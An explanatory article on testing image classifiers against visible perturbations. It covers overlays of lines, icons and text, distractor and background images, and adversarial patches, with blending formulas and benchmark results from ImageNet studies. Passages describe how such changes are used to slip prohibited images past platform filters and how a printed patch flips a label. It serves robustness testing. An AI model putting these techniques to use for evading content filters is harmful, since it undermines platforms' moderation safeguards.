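# Testing image classifiers with overlays, distractor images and adversarial patches

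## What overlays, distractor images and adversarial patches are

An image classifier is a program that labels a picture from a fixed list, such as "beagle", "teapot" or "fire engine". Overlays, distractor images and adversarial patches are visible changes to a picture that can turn a correct label into a wrong one, although a person can still tell what the picture shows. An overlay may be lines or repeated words drawn across a photograph. A distractor image may be a second photograph placed around the first. An adversarial patch is a small block of pixels that a computer has calculated to cause a wrong label, and it may be pasted onto one corner. Researchers call all these changes perturbations. They make them deliberately and count the wrong labels, because a classifier's accuracy on clean pictures is a poor guide to its accuracy on perturbed ones.

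### What a classifier takes in and gives out

The input is an array of numbers: the picture's height in pixels, times its width, times three for red, green and blue. A common size is 224 by 224 pixels, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each runs from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide by 255 so that the range is 0 to 1. The classifier puts these numbers through a long chain of simple operations, whose constants (the weights) training has fixed, and produces one score for every class on its list. A last step called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

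$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here z_i is the score of class i, and p_i is the classifier's "confidence" in that class. The class with the highest confidence becomes the label. The term is somewhat misleading, because nothing in the formula ensures that answers with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

Suppose a classifier had only three classes and scored a photograph of a beagle 6 for "beagle", 4 for "basset" and 1 for "toaster". Softmax turns these scores into confidences of 88%, 12% and less than 1%. If an addition to the picture raises the toaster score to 8 and leaves the other two unchanged, "toaster" rises to 87% and "beagle" drops to 12%. So a perturbation can make the label wrong by lowering the right score or by raising a wrong one. Because the confidences must add up to one over the listed classes, an ordinary classifier cannot report that something is in the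 way.

Most of the tests use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The name usually means the part used in a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that from 2012 on this part had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 pictures for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for the final test. The organisers kept the final test labels secret, so later researchers mostly measure on the validation pictures. A check of 1,500 test pictures by hand found 5 labelling errors.

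Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures for which the highest-scoring class matches the label. The competition came to rely on a more lenient measure, top-5 error, which counts a mistake only when the right class is missing from the classifier's five best guesses. It did so because every picture has only one label, however many things are in it. If a photograph labeled "strawberry" also contains an apple, the answer "apple" counts as wrong even though it names something in the picture. The same problem arises whenever a tester adds a second object to a photograph.

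Three families of model recur in the tests. The first is the convolutional network, which stacks many layers of small filters that slide across the picture, each responding to a local pattern such as an edge. Testers use the ResNet series of these networks most. Convolutional networks became the dominant approach in 2012, when one won the ImageNet competition with a top-5 error of 16.4%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

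*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into squares and treats them much as a language model treats words. With squares of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels becomes a sequence of 196 squares. The paper calls these squares "patches", but we call them "tiles" here to avoid confusion with adversarial patches. Any tile can affect any other from the first layer on, whereas a convolutional network combines distant parts of the picture only gradually, layer by layer.

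The third family, image-text models, is usually named after CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) presented in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained an image network and a text network on 400 million pictures from the internet and their accompanying text, so that the networks would turn a picture and its text into similar lists of numbers. To classify a picture, one gives the text network the class names and picks the name whose numbers are closest to the picture's. CLIP matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet this way without training on any of ImageNet's examples. It also learned to some extent to read text within pictures, which is important when the perturbation consists of words.

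### Invisible changes and visible ones

The best-known way of making a classifier fail leaves no trace that a person would notice. Write x for the clean picture, x′ for the changed one and ŷ for the wrong class that the attacker wants. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, state the traditional problem as follows: find the x′ that maximises log P(ŷ | x′), subject to

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

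The double bars stand for a norm, which measures how much the two pictures differ. To compute an Lp norm, you raise the size of each change to the power p, add the results, and take the p-th root. With p = 2, this gives ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows without limit, only the largest change counts, which gives the L∞ norm used in the formula. A typical ε is 4/255, which lets each number in the picture change by at most four of its 255 steps.

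Visible perturbations far exceed such a limit. If all 150,528 numbers in a picture change by the full 4/255, the L2 distance between the original and the changed picture is about 6. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels that changes every number under it by half the range gives a distance of about 43, although it covers only a twentieth of the picture. A grid with lines 4 pixels wide every 28 pixels, changing the numbers under it by the same amount, gives about 100. People can still easily recognise a dog behind that grid, so norms, though convenient to compute with, do not track what people can recognise.

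These tests replace ε with a judgement about whether a person would still give the right answer. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) presents a collection of test images built on this condition. If people can no longer tell what a picture shows, it has no right answer, and a wrong label is not evidence against the classifier. Whether an image meets the condition also depends on how specific the labels are. ImageNet has 120 breeds of dog among its classes, and a few lines across the muzzle may hide the difference between two terriers while leaving no doubt that the animal is a dog.

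Visible perturbations need their own tests because a classifier hardened against invisible changes may not withstand visible ones. The usual hardening method is adversarial training, in which the training pictures carry perturbations computed against the model. When Stimberg and colleagues tried it with an L∞ limit of 4/255, accuracy on their visible perturbations fell. They tried only that one strength, so the result may not generalise. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (2019) reports similar evidence for patches, from tests on faces and traffic signs. Once the patch covered a tenth of the picture or more, adversarial training did rather poorly, and so did randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a vote among the answers.

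### One dog, four perturbations

An overlay consists of lines, patterns, icons, text or another image that someone draws over all or much of a picture, without any access to the model under test. One example is a grid of lines over a 224 by 224 pixel photograph of a dog on a lawn, which covers about 27% of the pixels and leaves clean squares of the photograph in between. Another is a phrase repeated in rows across the whole photograph, sometimes in partly transparent letters that let the dog's fur show through. For most classifiers the letters are just another pattern of edges, but with a CLIP-style model the wording may also affect the prediction, since a word such as "toaster" is also the name of a class.

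A tester can also shrink the photograph of the dog to half its height and width and set it inside a picture of a desk, for example on the screen of a phone. The desk picture is then a distractor image, a second picture that a tester blends into, interleaves with or places around the one to be classified. The dog is intact but fills at most a quarter of the frame, and the other three quarters show objects that may have classes of their own. The distinction between overlays and distractor images is not sharp, since a half-transparent photograph laid over the whole dog could be called either.

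The fourth version leaves the dog almost untouched but adds a square of 50 by 50 pixels, containing a gaudy, meaningless swirl, in the bottom right corner. This square is an adversarial patch. A computer has adjusted its pixels step by step until they made a model give a wrong answer, or one particular wrong answer. The patch covers 5% of the picture and need not hide any part of the dog. In terms of the softmax example, a patch made to produce the answer "toaster" works mainly by raising the toaster score, whereas a grid has no target class and more probably disturbs the evidence for the dog.

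Brown and colleagues suspect that adversarial patches work because a classifier must give each image a single label. In their view, training therefore teaches the classifier to pick out the most conspicuous object, and a patch can be optimised to be more conspicuous than any real object. They did not run an experiment to test this explanation against others.

### How much area, how much knowledge

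The four versions differ in how much of the picture they change and how much their maker knows about the model. A maker who knows nothing about the model simply draws. A maker with query access can send pictures to the model, read the label or scores it returns, and keep the changes that made the answer worse. A maker who has the weights can use gradients to calculate, for all pixels at once, how to change each one so that the score for a wrong label rises fastest.

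| Maker's knowledge of the model | Small part of the picture | Whole picture or much of it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | An ordinary sticker or logo in the corner | Grid of lines; repeated text; the dog inside another photograph |
| Queries | A patch that trial and error improves | Lines or words that trial and error selects |
| Gradients | The usual adversarial patch | A computed pattern over the whole picture; also the invisible changes of the L∞ kind |

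Most tests fall in two of these cells, the top right and the bottom left. Overlays and patches are therefore hard to compare directly, because they differ in both area and knowledge. If a grid causes more errors than a patch, its larger area may be the whole reason. A fair comparison holds area or knowledge fixed. Brown and colleagues did this by pasting a plain photograph of a toaster where the toaster patch would go, at matching sizes. The photograph was far less effective, and because the areas were equal, the patch's advantage came from optimisation.

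The area a patch needs depends on the attack. Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing one pixel was enough to make a classifier mislabel most 32-by-32-pixel images. But the attacker fitted that pixel to each image separately and accepted any wrong label. A patch that must produce one chosen label on any image, at any position, has to be much larger.

The scale of knowledge is less tidy than the table suggests. A patch optimised on one model may be tested on another that its maker knows nothing about, and any effect it still has there is called transfer. Overlays, conversely, can depend on some knowledge of a model. Stimberg and colleagues consult no model when they produce a test picture, but they set the strength of their perturbations beforehand by searching for values that worsened the performance of one particular network. That network and its near relatives may therefore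 look slightly weaker than they would under settings chosen without using any model.

### Why researchers test for them

Much of the clutter in real photographs is there by accident or for innocent reasons. News pictures carry captions, picture agencies print watermarks over their samples, cameras stamp the date, and people photograph screens and shop windows. Because nobody adds this clutter to make a classifier fail, the useful measure is the classifier's average failure rate. Overlays and distractor images imitate such clutter, and a tester can make them easily without access to a model.

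Online platforms use classifiers to find pictures that break their rules, and people who want to post such pictures have a motive to alter them so that the filter misses what viewers can still make out. They do not care whether the alteration is visible. According to Stimberg and colleagues, who work at Google and Google DeepMind, this happens daily and at scale, and their test perturbations resemble ones used in attempts to get past Google's own filters. People can also try again after a failure, so an average over perturbations is a poor measure of the risk, since a filter that stops nine disguises out of ten may still let the picture through.

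Stickers are useful to an attacker who can reach the scene but not the image file. Invisible perturbations are hard to use in that situation because they require control over every pixel, while a patch only has to be printed. Brown and colleagues put a printed sticker on a table and changed a classifier's output from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%. Pictures from a real camera are also noisier than the files used in most patch tests. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) therefore tests ImageNet classifiers with patches alone and again with patches and random noise added to the picture.

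## Making overlays of lines, patterns, icons and text

To draw an overlay, a program goes through the picture pixel by pixel and mixes each clean value with the value that the overlay has in the same place. Graphics programmers call the usual rule alpha blending:

$$x' = (1 - a\,m)\,x + a\,m\,z$$

Here x is one of the numbers in the clean picture, z is the corresponding number in the overlay, and x′ is the result. The mask m sets where the overlay goes. It is 1 under a line or letter, between 0 and 1 along the smoothed edge of a letter, and 0 everywhere else. The opacity a ranges from 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 1, which replaces the picture with the overlay wherever the mask is 1. Some descriptions give the transparency instead, which is 1 − a.

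Suppose a pure red letter (255, 0, 0) covers a pixel of brown fur whose red, green and blue values are 180, 140 and 100. With an opacity of 0.2, the red value becomes 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 255 = 195, while green and blue drop to 112 and 80, which gives the fur a reddish tint. With an opacity of 0.8, the values are 240, 28 and 20, and the fur is barely visible.

The formula also gives the effect on edges. If two neighbouring pixels lie under the same letter, the overlay multiplies both by 1 − a and then adds the same amount to each, so their difference shrinks to 1 − a times what it was. A difference of 40 steps between a hair and its shadow becomes 32 at an opacity of 0.2 and 8 at an opacity of 0.8. The rim of the letter also creates a new edge, whose height is a times the difference between z and x. In the green channel of the fur pixel, that is 28 steps at an opacity of 0.2 and 112 at 0.8.

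An overlay both removes evidence and adds false evidence, so a tester cannot tell from a drop in accuracy which of the two caused it. One possible control is to fill the same mask with the average colour of the surrounding pixels, which hides just as much of the picture but creates much fainter edges.

### The 22 perturbations of the ImageNet obfuscation benchmark

Stimberg and colleagues use 22 perturbations, which they call obfuscations. They sort these into five groups but admit the sorting is very loose.

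| Group | What the methods do | Perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Colour changes | Alter colour or contrast in place | ColorNoiseBlocks, Halftoning, InvertLines, LowContrastTriangles (held out) |
| Transformations | Move, turn or bend parts of the picture | LineShift, PerspectiveTransform, RotateBlocks, RotateImage, SwirlWarp, WavyColorWarp |
| Compositions | Shrink the picture and give it new surroundings | BackgroundBlurComposition, HighContrastBorder, PhotoComposition, PerspectiveComposition (held out) |
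| Overlays | Draw or blend something over the picture | IconOverlay, ImageOverlay, Interleave, TextOverlay, ColorPatternOverlay (held out) |
| Machine-learning methods | Paste on ready-made patches, or repaint the picture in the style of a painting or texture | AdversarialPatches, StyleTransfer, Texturize |

Nineteen of these are for training and three are held out, so nobody may train a model on them before the test. (The appendix gives the number of training perturbations as 18, but its list has 19, as does the main text.) The held-out perturbations measure how well a model classifies pictures with a kind of change it was not trained on. Stimberg and colleagues chose these three because they span several groups, combine ideas from the training perturbations and are among the hardest. They also computed results for all 1,540 possible sets of three from the 22 perturbations. Their chosen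 set was among the hardest for every family of models except CLIP, so a low score on this test partly reflects a deliberately difficult selection.

For each picture, the program drew the values of each method's few parameters at random from ranges the team had tuned by hand. Stimberg and colleagues applied every method to every picture in ImageNet's training and validation sets, which produced about 29 million perturbed pictures. They could prepare these in advance because no method uses the tested model. Even the adversarial patches don't require it, because the program takes three existing ones from other researchers and pastes them onto the corners of a shrunken picture.

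### Cropping before drawing

ImageNet photographs come in many sizes and are usually shrunk before they reach a classifier. If a tester draws the overlay before this step, the overlay shrinks too. When a photograph's shorter side shrinks from 300 pixels to 224, a line 4 pixels wide becomes 3 pixels wide. If the shorter side starts at 1,500 pixels, the same line ends up 0.6 pixels wide. Because the line is then narrower than a pixel, its colour mixes with the photograph's and it looks fainter, much as if the tester had lowered its opacity to 0.6. The same setting would therefore produce a stronger perturbation on small photographs than on large ones.

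Stimberg and colleagues crop each picture to its centre and resize it to 224 by 224 pixels before drawing anything on it. None of their methods changes the size afterwards, so a strip of a given width takes up the same share of every picture, and no later crop cuts off part of the overlay.

This order changed how Stimberg and colleagues trained their own models. Training programs commonly cut random sections out of each photograph, but Stimberg and colleagues had to cut them out of the small version and enlarge them again. They treated the clean training pictures the same way for consistency, and they expect that this lowered their models' accuracy. It does not affect the ready-trained models they tested.

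### Inverting and shifting strips

Two of the methods have "line" in their names, but they divide the picture into strips and change those rather than drawing lines, so everything in the result still comes from the original photograph.

InvertLines divides the picture into horizontal or vertical strips of equal width and inverts the colours in every other strip. The direction and width vary from picture to picture. The program inverts each colour value by subtracting it from 255, so the brown fur pixel (180, 140, 100) becomes bluish (75, 115, 155). InvertLines is alpha blending with the picture's own negative as the overlay, stripes as the mask and an opacity of 1.

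Inverting the colours in half the strips swaps light and dark there. Edges and texture within each strip survive, because neighbouring pixels still differ by the same amount, but in the opposite direction. The method also adds a false edge wherever two strips meet. This edge is strong in very bright or very dark areas and almost invisible in medium grey, which barely changes when inverted. With the same parameters, a dog on a snowy field would therefore get much harsher stripes than a dog on a grey pavement.

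Inverting the strip at an opacity of 0.5 erases the picture in it, because every value x becomes 0.5x + 0.5(255 − x) = 127.5, which is a flat grey. Opacity measures the strength of a perturbation only when the overlay does not depend on the picture.

LineShift also works on horizontal or vertical strips, but it moves them by a fixed distance, horizontal strips alternately left and right and vertical strips alternately up and down. Pixels that leave the picture on one side reappear on the opposite side. The direction, strip width and distance all vary. If horizontal strips move by 10 pixels, the upright edge of a dog's leg in column 112 appears in column 102 in one strip and column 122 in the next, a break of 20 pixels. The line of the dog's back runs along the strips, so it mostly slides sideways without breaking.

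LineShift keeps every pixel in the picture, so no colour is lost, and fine texture survives as long as the strips are wider than its grain. It disrupts long contours that cross the strips, and so the overall shape. A model that relies on colour and fur might therefore do better on LineShift than one that relies on outlines.

Halftoning also uses only the photograph, but it discards the pixels and redraws the picture from marks, as old newspapers did. For each of the red, green and blue channels, the program divides the picture into blocks and replaces each block with a mark. The block's average brightness determines the size of a circle or square, the frequency of a zigzag line, or the number of scattered pixels. This removes detail finer than a block but keeps broad areas of light and colour.

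### Drawing new lines

In *A Suite of Incremental Image Degradation Operators for Testing Image Classification Algorithms* (2022), Swingler drew black or white lines, each one pixel wide, across images. Each line runs from a random point on the left or top edge to a random point on the right or bottom edge. Swingler added up to 30 lines, one at a time, and measured accuracy after each addition. Plotting accuracy against the number of lines shows how quickly a model fails. The benchmark of Stimberg and colleagues tests each perturbation only within one range of strengths.

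Six or seven lines, depending on the colour, cut ResNet50's accuracy from 100% to 50%. For EfficientNetB0, another convolutional network, it took 10 or 12. Swingler also scattered small black boxes, each 2 to 5 pixels high and wide, and 90 of them halved ResNet50's accuracy while changing 3% of the pixels. Like Stimberg and colleagues, he resized the pictures before drawing on them, so a one-pixel line was still one pixel wide when it reached the model.

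A handful of such lines covers only a few percent of a picture, while the grid over the dog on the lawn covers 27%. Because the lines hide so little, the false edges are the more likely cause of the errors, though Swingler did not test that. His sample was also small, at 590 photographs from ImageNet's training set. He chose only photographs that ResNet50 had classified correctly, so the starting figure of 100% is a result of the selection. The models had already seen these photographs in training and might do worse on new ones.

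Swingler suggests that such simple overlays may also work in front of a camera. In his one example, a person held a wire cake rack in front of their body, and an object detector's label changed from "person" to "dog".

### Patterns, icons and text

ColorPatternOverlay turns the photograph grey, then draws one of nine patterns over it in one of nine colours, with little transparency. This removes the photograph's own colours and adds a misleading one. Edges and texture nearly vanish under the pattern. At an opacity of 0.9, for example, a brightness difference of 40 steps shrinks to 4. Between the marks, the photograph keeps its light and dark areas, so its outlines remain visible there.

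The pattern probably lowers accuracy more than the loss of colour does. When Swingler reduced his test pictures completely to grey, all three of his models were still around 80% accurate. His results are only loosely comparable, because he used different models and pictures. A tester could check by running the grey photographs without the pattern as a separate condition.

For IconOverlay, Stimberg and colleagues lay a grid of small icons over the picture. Each grid repeats one of ten icons, and the number of icons and their transparency vary. The picture's colour and texture still show through the icons, but more weakly. Unlike a line, an icon has a closed outline, an inside and a recognisable shape, and it appears many times at regular intervals. A model may respond to each icon as a small object, or to the whole grid as a texture like that of a printed fabric. IconOverlay was very effective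 against older designs. Stimberg and colleagues found that the best of the Inception and ResNet models classified 97% of clean pictures correctly, but only 22% of pictures with the icon overlay.

TextOverlay repeats one of 13 pieces of text across the picture in one of nine colours, giving 117 combinations of text and colour. The size of the letters also varies. Stimberg and colleagues list no transparency parameter, so the letters are presumably solid. Solid letters would hide the colour, edges and texture beneath them, and their strokes would add short edges in many directions.

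If a tester doubles the size of the letters and the spacing between them, the text still covers about the same share of the picture, because the strokes and the gaps both become twice as wide. But the size of the letters affects which details the text hides, so two tests with the same coverage can give different results. In a picture of a dog, small text breaks up the fur everywhere and leaves the outline readable, while large text may hide an eye or the whole muzzle and leave patches of fur intact.

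### Lowering contrast in triangles

LowContrastTriangles draws nothing at all. The program uses triangles to divide the picture into three areas and reduces the contrast in each by a different factor. The size of the triangles varies, and so do the factors. Stimberg and colleagues do not print the formula, but a common way to lower contrast is to pull every value v towards a fixed grey level g:

$$v' = g + c\,(v - g)$$

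With g = 128 and a factor c of 0.2, the fur pixel (180, 140, 100) becomes roughly (138, 130, 122), which is close to grey. This is also alpha blending, with a flat grey overlay, a mask that covers the whole area and an opacity of 1 − c.

The picture loses local contrast and much of the strength of its colours. A difference of 40 steps shrinks to 8, but every outline stays where it was. If the whole picture had the same low contrast, a program could stretch the values back to their full range before classification and lose little except through rounding. This does not work for three areas with three different factors, because no single stretch is right for all of them. The borders between the areas also add false edges that run straight through whatever the picture shows.

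The method is a useful complement to the others because it does not hide or move any pixels, so missing parts of the object cannot explain a model's errors.

### Publishing the pictures without the code

Stimberg and colleagues released the perturbed images and the code for testing a model on them, but not the code that makes the perturbations. They reasoned that people could use that code to get harmful images past automatic filters, whereas a fixed set of ImageNet photographs would be of little use for this. Anyone who wants to perturb other images has to reimplement and retune the methods, because the settings suit only ImageNet photographs of one size.

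They do not claim that the missing code is much of an obstacle. They say that ordinary image editors already offer such changes, that earlier work got past commercial image classifiers with widely available ones, and that attackers can easily think of more elaborate methods. Their appendix also describes each of the 22 methods in a few lines, from which a competent programmer could rebuild most of them. The missing code probably matters little to someone who only needs to get a few pictures past a filter.

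Researchers lose more because the appendix names the parameters and gives the number of patterns, colours and texts, but not the ranges for widths, distances or transparency. A rebuilt TextOverlay is therefore a different test, and its scores are not comparable with the published ones. Researchers also cannot sample new parameters for the same photograph to see whether a model's failure depended on, for example, where the letters were placed. However, releasing finished pictures ensures that every team tests its models on the same ones, which is the main purpose of a benchmark.

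### Drawing overlays with open tools

A tester who needs overlays on other pictures can use one of several free programming libraries. Their main purpose is data augmentation, that is, making varied copies of training pictures, but the same functions can produce test pictures. *AugLy* (2022) presents a library with more than 100 such changes for pictures, sound, text and video, which its developers modelled on what people do to files online. Its documentation lists these functions, among others:

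| Function | Result with the default settings | Adjustable settings |
|---|---|---|
| overlay_text | Randomly chosen characters, red and opaque, at the left edge and halfway down; their size is 15% of the picture's shorter side | Characters, font, size, colour, opacity, position |
| overlay_stripes | White, opaque, unbroken horizontal stripes | Width, density, angle, colour, opacity; solid, dashed or dotted |
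| overlay_emoji | One opaque smiling face with heart-shaped eyes; its size is 15% of the picture's height | Emoji, size, opacity, position |

AugLy's defaults are much milder than the benchmark's versions, except perhaps for the stripes. One emoji at 15% of the height takes up about 2% of a square picture, whereas IconOverlay spreads a grid of icons over it. The text appears once instead of filling the picture, and its characters are random. To imitate the benchmark, a tester would have to call the functions repeatedly at different positions and choose real words. AugLy also has a function that applies a change only inside a mask the user supplies. Using it with a striped mask and a function that inverts colours would reproduce InvertLines.

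AugLy sets the sizes of text and emoji as fractions of the photograph's size, so an overlay scales with the photograph and a tester can draw it before resizing. A later crop can still cut into the overlay, and in a wide photograph it might remove the beginning of a line of text that starts at the left edge.

The library can pick one change at random from a list, or apply a change with a set probability. It can also record what it did to each picture, and the developers recommend using these records to compare a model's performance by type and strength of change. The benchmark only partly allows this comparison, because Stimberg and colleagues aimed to make all perturbations roughly equal in strength.

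*Overlay Elements*, a worked example for the popular augmentation library Albumentations, draws red text on a small white rectangle and then pastes the result onto the picture. If the whole rectangle is pasted, it also hides the photograph between the letters, and the mask in the blending formula is a solid block instead of the shapes of the letters. Augraphy, a library that imitates flaws in printed and scanned documents, draws lines with gaps and blurred edges. One of its examples places three to five black horizontal lines, each two pixels thick, at random heights and adds random noise to them. These lines look more like scratches or printer faults than Swingler's do, and they suit a test of accidental clutter better than a test of deliberate disguise.

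## Adding a distractor image or a new background

A tester can add a second photograph to a picture in four ways: blend it over the first, alternate strips of the two, shrink the first and place it on the second, or cut an object out of the second and paste it into the first. Like lines and icons, the second photograph hides details the classifier could use and adds false edges. It also usually shows objects the classifier was trained to recognize, so the classifier can label one of those instead.

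| Operation | What the tester sets | What is left of a 224 by 224 picture |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | Second photograph, opacity | Every pixel, but fainter; half of each value at an opacity of 0.5 |
| Interleaving | Second photograph, strip width and direction, opacity | Half the pixels, at their original size and place |
| Embedding | Second photograph, size, position, sometimes perspective | The whole scene in fewer pixels; a quarter of the area at half the side length |
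| Pasting an object | Object, size, position | Everything outside the object's outline |

### Blending and interleaving two photographs

In the obfuscation benchmark, ImageOverlay adds a distractor image by alpha blending. Stimberg and colleagues lay one of ten photographs over the whole picture, and vary which photograph they use and how transparent it is. At an opacity of 0.5, the picture and the overlay each lose half their contrast.

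At 50% opacity, a desk blended over a dog gives exactly the same picture as a dog blended over a desk, so nothing in the pixels makes "dog" a more correct answer than "desk". MixUp, a training method that blends photographs in the same way, gives each blend both labels, weighted by each photograph's share. A test that accepts only one label needs photographs or an opacity that make that label the right answer.

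Interleave cuts both photographs into horizontal or vertical strips and alternates them. It resembles InvertLines but uses a second photograph instead of the picture's negative. The added strips are slightly transparent, so the dog shows faintly through them.

With strips of equal width, half the dog's pixels remain at any width, but the width may still affect the result. Strips 16 pixels wide can line up with a vision transformer's tiles, so that 98 of its 196 tiles show only the dog and the other 98 show almost only the desk. With strips 8 pixels wide, every tile contains some of both. Two tests that hide the same share of the picture may therefore differ in difficulty, and the difference may be larger for some kinds of model than for others.

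### A picture inside a picture

PhotoComposition shrinks the picture by a variable factor and places it at a random position on a photograph. Shrinking the dog picture to half its side length, from 224 by 224 pixels to 112 by 112, leaves it covering a quarter of the frame. At 70% of the side length it would cover 49%, and at 30% only 9%.

Shrinking the picture keeps the whole scene, but fine detail such as a whisker fades, as do thin lines drawn before resizing. A vision transformer also has fewer tiles showing the scene. The small picture fills 49 tiles if its edges line up with the tile edges. If it is misaligned both horizontally and vertically, it touches 64 tiles, of which only 36 lie wholly inside it.

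A drop in accuracy on such a composite may come from the shrinking or from the new surroundings. Two other methods in the benchmark could help separate these causes. BackgroundBlurComposition places the shrunken picture on a blurred copy of itself, and HighContrastBorder reduces the picture's contrast and surrounds it with random pixels. A tester could keep the picture's size and position fixed, compare accuracy on the blurred background with accuracy on a different photograph, and attribute most of the difference to the photograph. The published scores do not allow this comparison directly because each method has its own range of settings.

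PerspectiveComposition, one of the three held-out perturbations, places the picture in one of 14 photographs, at a fixed spot that suits the scene, such as a phone screen or a window pane. It tilts the picture to fit, and small parts of the photograph may cover it. CLIP models did better on this perturbation than ImageNet-trained models with the same type of image network, but slightly worse on the other two held-out perturbations. Stimberg and colleagues think CLIP's training data may have contained similar pictures, since photographs of screens and windows are common, but they did not check this.

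ImageOverlay, Interleave and PhotoComposition all draw on the same ten photographs, so a difference between a model's scores on these three cannot come from one method using photographs that are more distracting than another's.

### Two right answers

If the second photograph shows a cat, a test with one label per picture counts "cat" as an error even though a cat is there, just as it does with the apple in the photograph labelled "strawberry". The test's failure rate therefore includes both real mistakes and defensible answers, and a larger sample does not separate them.

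Stimberg and colleagues avoid this by adding only photographs that show no object from the 16 broad groups they score models on. These groups, which include dogs, birds, cars and clocks, together contain 207 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The scoring program averages the model's confidence over the classes in each group and takes the group with the highest average as the answer.

The program therefore cannot return a phone around the dog as the answer. "Cellular telephone" is an ImageNet class, but it belongs to none of the 16 groups, so the program ignores any confidence the model assigns to it. If another team scored the same pictures on all 1,000 classes, the phone would again be a second right answer, so whether a photograph is a safe distractor depends on the list of classes used.

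This precaution makes errors easier to interpret, but it also excludes some of the most confusing distractors. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter can add an object that the filter recognizes reliably. To study how such an object competes with the original subject, a tester needs objects that draw the classifier toward another label without making that label correct for the image.

Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, took 4,050 photographs from nine broad classes and had an image-editing model insert one to four distractor objects into each. A bird cage suggests "bird" without being a bird, so they called it aligned in a photograph of a bird and conflicting in a photograph of a vehicle. They called a television irrelevant in both. People checked that the original object was unchanged and that the right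 answer still held.

Conflicting objects lowered accuracy most, and aligned ones did little or no harm. This suggests that clutter alone was not responsible, since a bird cage would then do as much damage beside a bird as beside a car. Accuracy also fell as the number or size of the added objects increased. However, Bae and colleagues tested four vision-language models that write out their reasoning before answering questions about pictures in words, and an ordinary classifier might respond differently.

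A question makes the label problem easier because it identifies which part of the picture matters. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) describes a test that adds notes to pictures of mathematical and logical problems. Each note must be true but irrelevant to the question. Some tests in *Back to the Question* (2026) use a vision-language model to screen the distractor photographs for "answerability", presumably to remove those that would provide their own answer to the question. An ordinary classifier receives no question, so the tester has to remove the ambiguity from the picture or from the list of classes.

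### Keeping the object and replacing its background

The tester can also keep the object and replace the background. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) did this in *Noise or Signal* with ImageNet-9, which Bae's team later used. ImageNet-9's nine classes are dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish, with 450 test pictures each.

To make a composite, the researchers cut an object out along its outline with the program GrabCut. They covered the object in another photograph with repeated copies of a strip from elsewhere in that scene, then pasted the first object on top. Because the second object is gone, the background can suggest a class such as "fish" without showing a fish, and the picture has only one right answer. For the test set, they also checked the backgrounds by hand and discarded any that still contained an object of the class.

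Two versions of the test differ only in where the background comes from. Mixed-Same takes it from another image of the same class, while Mixed-Rand takes it from an image of a randomly chosen class. Both versions have rough outlines from cutting and pasting, so the difference in a classifier's accuracy between them measures the effect of the background's class.

This gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for five classifiers trained on ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for five that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes alone. They examined whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger size explained the difference, but neither accounted for much of it.

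Their results also show why Mixed-Same is necessary. The ImageNet-trained classifiers scored 91% to 97% on the unaltered pictures and 70% to 85% on Mixed-Same. Each lost 11 to 21 points between the two, more than it lost between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand. Rough edges, traces of the old background and mismatched scenes may all have contributed to the first drop. A tester who compared Mixed-Rand only with the unaltered pictures would attribute the loss to misleading backgrounds, although it comes largely from the editing.

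Backgrounds affect the classifier far more when the tester searches for the worst one. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The most effective insect background made it answer "insect" for 52% of the non-insect objects. The average gap and the worst-case figure describe the same weakness, but the worst case requires an attacker who can try many backgrounds and see the classifier's answers.

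Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, used a graded scale instead of sorting backgrounds into matching and mismatched. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet photographs and used an inpainting program, which generates a plausible continuation of the scene, to fill the gaps. Xiao's team had avoided such programs because one might fill a gap in a flower with an insect. Bersch's team had people supervise the inpainting, repeat it where necessary and keep only the backgrounds that passed inspection.

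The scale measures the distance between two classes using ten trained classifiers. The last layer of each classifier has a list of weights for every class, and two classes are close if their lists point in similar directions, averaged over the ten classifiers. For a background that once contained a hen, other birds are among the closest classes and most vehicles are much farther away. The team pasted objects from 918 classes onto 260 of the backgrounds, which gave 953,862 pictures. The objects covered about a tenth of the frame on average.

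All 35 models became less accurate as the distance grew. Accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points between the nearest 25 ranks and the farthest 25, with an average drop of 14.5. Some of this drop could reflect harder objects or backgrounds at the far end, but 9.9 points remained after the team allowed for position, size and the difficulty of each background and cut-out object.

The result depends on how distance is measured. When Bersch and colleagues ranked classes by a dictionary-like hierarchy or by CLIP's text network, the curves had a different shape. For reasons the team does not know, a minority of backgrounds also departed from the average, with accuracy rising with distance. These were more often scenes with people or buildings than natural landscapes.

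The researchers also examined which class each image tile supported inside one vision transformer. In some of the errors, many tiles supported the pasted object, but the model's final answer was still wrong. The right class was among the model's top five guesses in 98.7% of these cases, so a top-5 score would count almost all of them as correct, while a top-1 score counts them all as errors.

### Pasting a foreign object into the scene

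In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) added one object to an otherwise unchanged scene. For example, they cut an elephant out of one photograph along its outline and pasted it into a photograph of a living room. They then moved it across the room in steps of 10 pixels, which can produce about a thousand test images from one pair of photographs.

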